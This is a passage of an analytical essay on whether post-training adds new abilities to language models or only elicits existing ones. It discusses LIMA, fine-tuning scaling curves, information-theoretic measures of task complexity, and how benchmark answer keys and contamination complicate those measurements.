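Whether training seems to elicit an ability or create one also depends on the number of attempts allowed. Suppose a problem takes 30 steps and a model gets each one right half the time. Its chance of solving the whole problem is about one in a billion per attempt, which puts the problem out of reach. If training raises the success rate of each step to 90%, that chance becomes 4%, and the model will almost certainly solve the problem within 256 attempts. The model could already do each step before training, so each improvement looks like elicitation, but together they make the whole solution reachable for the first time. Whether to call this a new capability depends partly on whether one counts steps or solutions. By the strict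 definition, an ability is new only if no amount of sampling from the base model would have revealed it, which no finite experiment can establish.

### From open problems in maths to two-option questions

Models have since solved open problems in mathematics. In October 2026, an OpenAI system refuted the exponential time hypothesis, which said that any method for solving 3-SAT, a logic problem, must take exponential time. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Fortnow, 2026) describes the result and its machine-checked proof. There was no answer to memorise, and nobody can produce such a proof by learning an answer format or guessing among options. The proof took reasoning far beyond what commonsense benchmarks test.

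The proof alone does not show which stage of training supplied that reasoning, because the system that produced it had been through both pretraining and post-training and may also have used extensive search. To find out what post-training added, one would have to test the base model with the same tools and number of attempts.

The results on maths and string functions show that post-training can sometimes add reasoning, but they are much weaker evidence that a higher score on WinoGrande or PIQA reflects new reasoning. The clearest gains came from problems with several dependent steps, where a model had to combine skills it already had. Many two-option commonsense questions need only one or two everyday inferences, so they require less combining of skills.

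Rewards for correct answers are also less informative when there are only two options. If a model reasons soundly in 20% of its attempts and guesses in the rest, it will be right 60% of the time, and two thirds of the rewarded solutions will be guesses. On a maths problem with a thousand possible answers, random guesses would earn almost none of the rewards.

A model can learn to answer better while relying less on its written reasoning. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 kinds of puzzle and measured how much its answers changed when they cut the reasoning short. Reinforcement learning generally raised accuracy, but on 19 of the 40 kinds of puzzle, the answers came to depend less on the reasoning. Where the reasoning had little effect after training, training the model to answer directly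 worked about as well.

Ni and colleagues included CommonsenseQA in a comparison of Qwen and Llama models before and after reinforcement learning, and both families improved. But they report only accuracy, which cannot separate new reasoning from format or stored knowledge. A better test would follow the design of the string experiment by training a model on questions that combine two everyday inferences, then testing it on questions that combine three, with written answers instead of options.

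## How much information post-training has to add

Pass@k shows whether a base model ever reaches a correct answer. Researchers have also measured how much post-training must add before the model answers correctly most of the time, counting training examples, changed weights and, most recently, bits. If a few hundred bytes are enough, nearly everything the task requires must already be in the base model.

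### A thousand examples

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns almost all of its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that later training teaches it which formats to use when it interacts with people. If so, a fairly small set of examples should be enough to turn a base model into a good assistant.

"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" fine-tuned LLaMA 65B on exactly 1,000 examples to produce a model called LIMA. Three quarters of the examples came from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and Reddit, and the researchers wrote most of the rest. Crowdworkers compared LIMA's answers to 300 prompts with those of other assistants. They rated LIMA's answer as equal or better in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, 58% with Google's Bard and 65% with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained on human feedback. LIMA also did better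 than the same base model fine-tuned on the 52,000 Alpaca examples. In a separate test of a 7B model, increasing the number of examples up to 16-fold did not make its answers more helpful, as rated by ChatGPT.

The prompts were requests for things like parenting advice, recipes and comedy sketches, which have no answer key. The results are good evidence that a thousand examples can teach a style people like, but they provide little evidence about accuracy on a benchmark.

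### Scores that kept rising

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, used tests with right answers. They fine-tuned Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral base models on up to 10,000 or so examples of maths, coding, instruction following and multi-hop questions, which require combining two facts. Scores followed a power law in the number of examples *D*:

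$$P = a D^{1/b}.$$

For Llama 3 8B on GSM8K, *a* is 19.47 and *b* is 7.66. The curve gives 35% after 100 examples, 48% after 1,000 and 62% after all 7,500. Each tenfold increase in examples multiplies the score by about 1.35, compared with only 1.10 on coding, where *b* is 23.43. The law cannot hold indefinitely, since the maths curve would pass 100% at about 280,000 examples.

To find out what the extra examples taught, Raghavendra and colleagues had GPT-4o label the errors in the models' wrong answers. Format errors stopped falling after about 100 examples, while reasoning errors kept falling. According to the fitted curve, Llama 3 8B gained about 27 points on GSM8K after that stage, so answer format cannot explain that gain. They also report that the total number of mistakes tracked reasoning errors (r² of 0.98) more closely than format errors (0.93), but this adds little evidence because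 the comparison uses four versions of the model and both figures are high.

They also fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on the LIMA examples and compared it with a version fine-tuned on 1,000 GSM8K problems. The LIMA version answered 14.7% of the GSM8K test correctly, and the GSM8K version 46.5%. Yet GPT-4o, using the instructions from the LIMA study, preferred the LIMA version's answer 84.4% of the time and the GSM8K version's 0.24% of the time. A judge that rewards a chatty style can therefore miss a large difference in accuracy, which weakens the original evidence for the hypothesis.

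Their last experiment used 100 news events from after the model's knowledge cutoff. Fine-tuning on the events raised the base model's score on multi-hop questions about them from 12% to 37%. A version first trained on multi-hop questions about older facts rose from 27% to 55%. Post-training can therefore add facts. This refutes the claim that all knowledge comes from pretraining, but not Zhou and colleagues' weaker claim that it comes "almost entirely" from pretraining.

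The benefit of the practice is harder to classify. When the prompt stated the relevant event, the base model answered 34% of the multi-hop questions correctly and the practised version 71%. A version fine-tuned on the LIMA examples, which did not target multi-hop questions, got 48%. Learning to respond as an assistant may therefore account for 14 points of the practised version's 37-point gain.

### Elicitation without "superficial"

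Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, accepts much of the idea behind the hypothesis but rejects the word "superficial". Lambert compares a base model to a Formula 1 chassis, which a team keeps for a season while making the car much faster in other ways. For example, the Allen Institute for AI raised the average benchmark score of its OLMoE Instruct model from 35 to 48 almost entirely by changing the post-training.

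Lambert objects that a few thousand examples can change a model's style and its results on a narrow set of evaluations, but often not its harder capabilities. Reinforcement learning on maths problems can teach a base model to write long chains of reasoning, which raise its scores on other reasoning tests. Lambert considers this change far from superficial, even if the underlying abilities came from pretraining.

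Lambert has also become more cautious about elicitation. In an earlier Interconnects essay, *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, Lambert called the success of reinforcement learning the "ultimate endorsement" of the elicitation theory. In the September 2026 revision of the book, Lambert expects the theory to hold only for lighter post-training. Reinforcement learning for DeepSeek-R1 used about 5% as many GPU hours as pretraining, and Lambert expects developers to keep increasing the amount.

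*Continually self-improving AI* (2026) maintains that no amount of post-training can elicit a capability the model never acquired in pretraining. This is true by definition if "elicit" means bringing out what is already there. If it also includes teaching, the experiments with new facts and invented string functions are evidence against the claim.

Much of this disagreement comes from the wording. The same model can gain a lot from a few examples and still need many more to reach its best score, and each side emphasizes one of these findings.

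### The length of the shortest program

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, restate the hypothesis so that the required score is part of the claim. They define a task *T* by its possible inputs and outputs, how likely each input is, and a rule for scoring outputs. A program's score is its average over all the inputs, weighted by how likely they are. Task complexity is the length in bits of the shortest program *P* that scores at least *δ*:

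$$C(T_\delta) = \min_P \{\text{len}(P) : \text{score}(P) \ge \delta\}.$$

For 90% on school maths problems, that program would presumably be very long, because it has to handle English as well as arithmetic. A program that can also use a model's weights *θ* may be much shorter, since the weights do not count towards its length. The length of the shortest such program is written *C*(*T*<sub>δ</sub> | *θ*). The information that the model holds about the task is the difference:

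$$I(T_\delta; \theta) = C(T_\delta) - C(T_\delta \mid \theta).$$

If the shortest program for a task took 10 billion bits without the model and 5,000 with it, the model would hold all but 5,000 of the 10 billion bits. In this framework, the hypothesis is that many useful tasks need a long program without a pretrained model but only a short one with it.

This answers Raghavendra and colleagues by treating the information needed to reach each score separately. A model might need 1,000 bits to reach 70% and a million to reach 80%. Its scores could therefore keep rising with more data even if reaching 70% took little information.

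No method can compute the length of the shortest program in general, but the length of any program that reaches the score is an upper limit on it. Vergara-Browne and colleagues therefore looked for short programs that reach the score.

### Three ways to write one

The programs correspond to three common ways of adapting a model.

- **Compressed data.** The program contains some training examples and fine-tunes the model on them before answering. The model itself compresses the examples: a token to which it gives probability *p* takes about −log₂ *p* bits, so a token it expects half the time costs one bit and a one-in-a-thousand token about ten. The program unpacks each batch, trains on it, then unpacks the next with the updated model.
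- **Small weight changes.** The program contains a finished LoRA update and adds it to the model. Its length is mostly the number of trained values times the bits used for each. The 13-number update that raised Qwen's maths scores would take 208 bits plus the code to apply it.
- **Prompts.** The program contains a compressed prompt with a few solved examples, sometimes with an explanation of the task, and leaves the weights unchanged.

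The length includes the Python script but not standard software libraries or the computing power used to find the program. Prompts gave the best results at the shortest lengths, compressed data at medium lengths, and weight changes at the longest.

Measuring a task by how much information training must add is an older idea. *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020) adapted RoBERTa to a language task with about 200 trained numbers, which take up less than a kilobyte. More recently, *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters can recover up to half of the gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one.

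### What short programs achieved

Vergara-Browne and colleagues tested SmolLM3 3B, Olmo3 7B and Olmo3 32B on GSM8K, English-to-French translation and IFEval. The requests in IFEval include rules that a program can check, such as using only lowercase letters. Without adaptation, the three pretrained models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K.

| Pretrained model | Task | Program length | Score |
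|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo3 32B | maths | 545 bytes | 72.2% |
| Olmo3 32B | maths | 151 kilobytes | 78.4% |
| Olmo3 7B | translation | 499 bytes | 34.4 BLEU |
| Olmo3 7B | maths | 625 kilobytes | 67.6% |
| Olmo3 7B | instructions | 3.1 megabytes | 68.5% |
| SmolLM3 3B | maths | 6.2 gigabytes | 58.4% |

In the first two rows, Olmo3 32B reached 72.2% with 545 bytes, and roughly 150 kilobytes more added only 6.2 points. Even the largest programs did not improve much on 78.4%. The translation program, also about half a kilobyte, raised Olmo3 7B above its initial 22.6 BLEU.

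If the 545-byte program used the prompt-based method, the script took up 3,704 of its 4,358 bits, leaving only about 82 bytes for the compressed prompt. That is far too little to teach a model arithmetic, so the gain must have come almost entirely from abilities the model already had. But the result cannot show how much of the gain was due to the answer format, because a solved example shows a model both how to present an answer and how to work towards it, and either lesson takes very few bits.

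The 6.2-gigabyte figure overstates how much SmolLM3 had to learn, because it reflects how Vergara-Browne and colleagues stored the update. A model with 3 billion weights at 16 bits each takes up about 6 gigabytes, so the "program" was evidently a complete copy of the fine-tuned model. They put the whole GSM8K training set at about 30 million bits, or 3.75 megabytes. A program containing that data and the training instructions could in principle recreate the same weights, so the shortest program is at most a few megabytes. They use nearly the same argument against an earlier method that stores a fine-tuning update at one bit per weight, which for SmolLM3 would take 100 times as much space as the data.

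Another definition of superficial knowledge limits which part of the model may change. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) counts as superficial only what a model can gain by changing its final output layer, and concludes that reasoning tasks need more. When Vergara-Browne and colleagues changed only that layer in Olmo3 7B, the resulting programs were neither short nor accurate. Bringing out an ability can take few bits but still require a prompt or changes that affect earlier layers.

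### What post-training changed

Models that had already been through post-training were then given the same kinds of program. Olmo3 7B needed no more than about 10,000 bits, or 1.25 kilobytes, to get close to its best score. Before post-training, it had needed 500 times as much on maths and 2,500 times as much on instructions.

In the terms of the definition, post-training added information about these tasks to the weights. The quantity that nobody can estimate, *C*(*T*<sub>δ</sub>), cancels when one compares the two versions of the model:

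$$I(T_\delta; \theta_{\text{post}}) - I(T_\delta; \theta_{\text{pre}}) = C(T_\delta \mid \theta_{\text{pre}}) - C(T_\delta \mid \theta_{\text{post}}).$$

The right-hand side cannot exceed its first term, so post-training added at most 625 kilobytes of information about GSM8K to reach a score of 67.6%. Olmo3's post-training data came to about 180 gigabytes, but most of it concerned other things or repeated what the model could already do.

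The bound applies only to scores that the pretrained model could reach. Post-training also raised SmolLM3's best GSM8K score from 58.4% to 82.8%, and no program tested on the pretrained version came close to 82.8%. The 24-point gain could come from new reasoning, or from better elicitation than those programs provided.

The post-training data of both models also included training material for GSM8K and IFEval. Vergara-Browne and colleagues acknowledge that this could partly explain why the post-trained models needed so little added information. Post-training had already supplied the kind of examples that a program would otherwise have had to contain.

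### How little counts as "little"

The experiments show that a pretrained model needs very little added information to reach fairly high scores on some demanding tasks. Whether that makes the training superficial depends on a threshold that nobody has agreed on, and Vergara-Browne and colleagues decline to set one. 151 kilobytes is tiny compared with the 24 terabytes of text in Olmo3's pretraining, but as plain English it is about 25,000 words, enough for a substantial manual on how to solve school maths problems.

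A short program can also add something new to a model. The definitions of the 25 invented string functions would probably fit in a few kilobytes, yet no model could have learned them in pretraining. A small number of added bits therefore doesn't show that the model could already do the task.

Program length also doesn't account for running time. A program that plays perfect chess by searching every possible continuation would be very short, but it couldn't finish its first move in a practical amount of time. Perfect chess therefore has low complexity by this measure, even without a model. Similarly, training may add a useful ability while barely changing the measured complexity if it lets a model quickly find an answer that it could previously find only by a vast search.

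The estimates can also be far too high, because they depend on how well the method compresses what post-training adds. In *The Behavioral Rate of Fine-Tuning*, David, Caillon and Allauzen (2026) looked for the smallest compressed LoRA update that keeps 90% of the gain from fine-tuning. At about one bit per value, one compression method kept 86% of the gain on GSM8K and another kept 3%, although the second reproduced the weights slightly more accurately. They also found that the same training data needed different numbers of bits in different base models, and that the ranking of datasets by bits needed changed from model to model. A dataset such as Commonsense170K therefore doesn't add a fixed amount of information to every model.

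Compression sometimes improved a model. David and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on maths questions paired with the right final answers but reasoning from other questions. Its GSM8K score fell from 77.6% to 23.7%. When they heavily compressed the update, the score rose to 82.9%, higher than before training. Shrinking the update produced much of the recovery, so the training had apparently pushed the model too far in a partly useful direction. The small useful part is very unlikely to have taught the model sound reasoning, since the worked solutions did not match their questions.

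### An answer key in 125 bytes

Small benchmarks raise a further problem because their answers take up little space. The answer to a two-option question takes one bit, so the key to 1,000 such questions fits in 125 bytes. A program that reads the answers from that key in order scores 100% without a language model. Keys to the five commonsense benchmarks would be nearly as small.

| Benchmark | Questions | Bits per answer | Size of the key |
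|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande | 1,267 | 1 | 158 bytes |
| PIQA | 1,838 | 1 | 230 bytes |
| CommonsenseQA | 1,221 | 2.32 | 354 bytes |
| Social IQA | 1,954 | 1.58 | 387 bytes |
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 2 | 2,511 bytes |

Together they take about 3.6 kilobytes, so a 151-kilobyte program would have room for 41 copies. A lower score requires even less information. Storing half of the answer key to 1,000 two-option questions takes 500 bits, and guessing the rest gives about 75% accuracy. The most efficient code would need only about 189 bits for the same accuracy.

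The formal definition rules out this trick because it averages a program's score over every question the task could pose. If there are practically unlimited questions, a key to 1,000 of them barely raises the average. But experiments use finite tests, where a short program is evidence of stored ability only if the test questions were new to both the program and the model.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues built their programs from training questions, so the programs should not contain the test answers. But a pretrained model could still have memorised the test. A short prompt might then be enough to elicit the answers, and the model would seem to need very little added information to do the task. Memorised training examples would also make the programs shorter, since a model can compress text it knows almost word for word into very few bits. Raghavendra and colleagues checked for contamination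 by testing their maths models on GSM1k, a newer set of similar problems, and saw a similar rise with more training. Memorised answers are therefore unlikely to explain their curve, but the check did not cover SmolLM3 or Olmo3.

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose a measure that gives no credit for an answer key. It adds up the bits needed to encode each training answer just before the model trains on it, then subtracts the bits that the finished model would need for the same number of new answers:

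$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta_{i-1}; x_i, y_i) - n\,L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*).$$

Here *ℓ* is the loss, in bits, on one training answer, and *L*<sub>test</sub> is the finished model's average loss on new questions. If 1,000 two-option answers are random, the loss is one bit per answer both during training and on new questions, so the result is 1,000 − 1,000 = 0. The model may have memorised every training answer, but it learned nothing that helps with new ones. If a simple rule determines the answers and the model learns it after ten questions, the result is 10 − 0 = 10 bits.

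Learning the format also adds to the total, but only briefly, at the start of training. Suppose a base model initially gives the two permitted labels a combined probability of one in a thousand. The first answer then takes about 11 bits to encode, ten for the format and one for the choice. Once the model has learned the labels, each answer takes one bit until it also learns how to choose between them. Donoway and colleagues use toy models to distinguish this early drop in bits per answer from learning a capability.

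*Bits That Count* applies the measure to language models and reports that, in many cases, a few bits in a single example are enough to produce a large part of a model's best performance. It interprets this as a sign of elicitation. But if the pretraining data included the test questions, one example might also prompt a model to recall their answers, and the measure could not distinguish the two cases.
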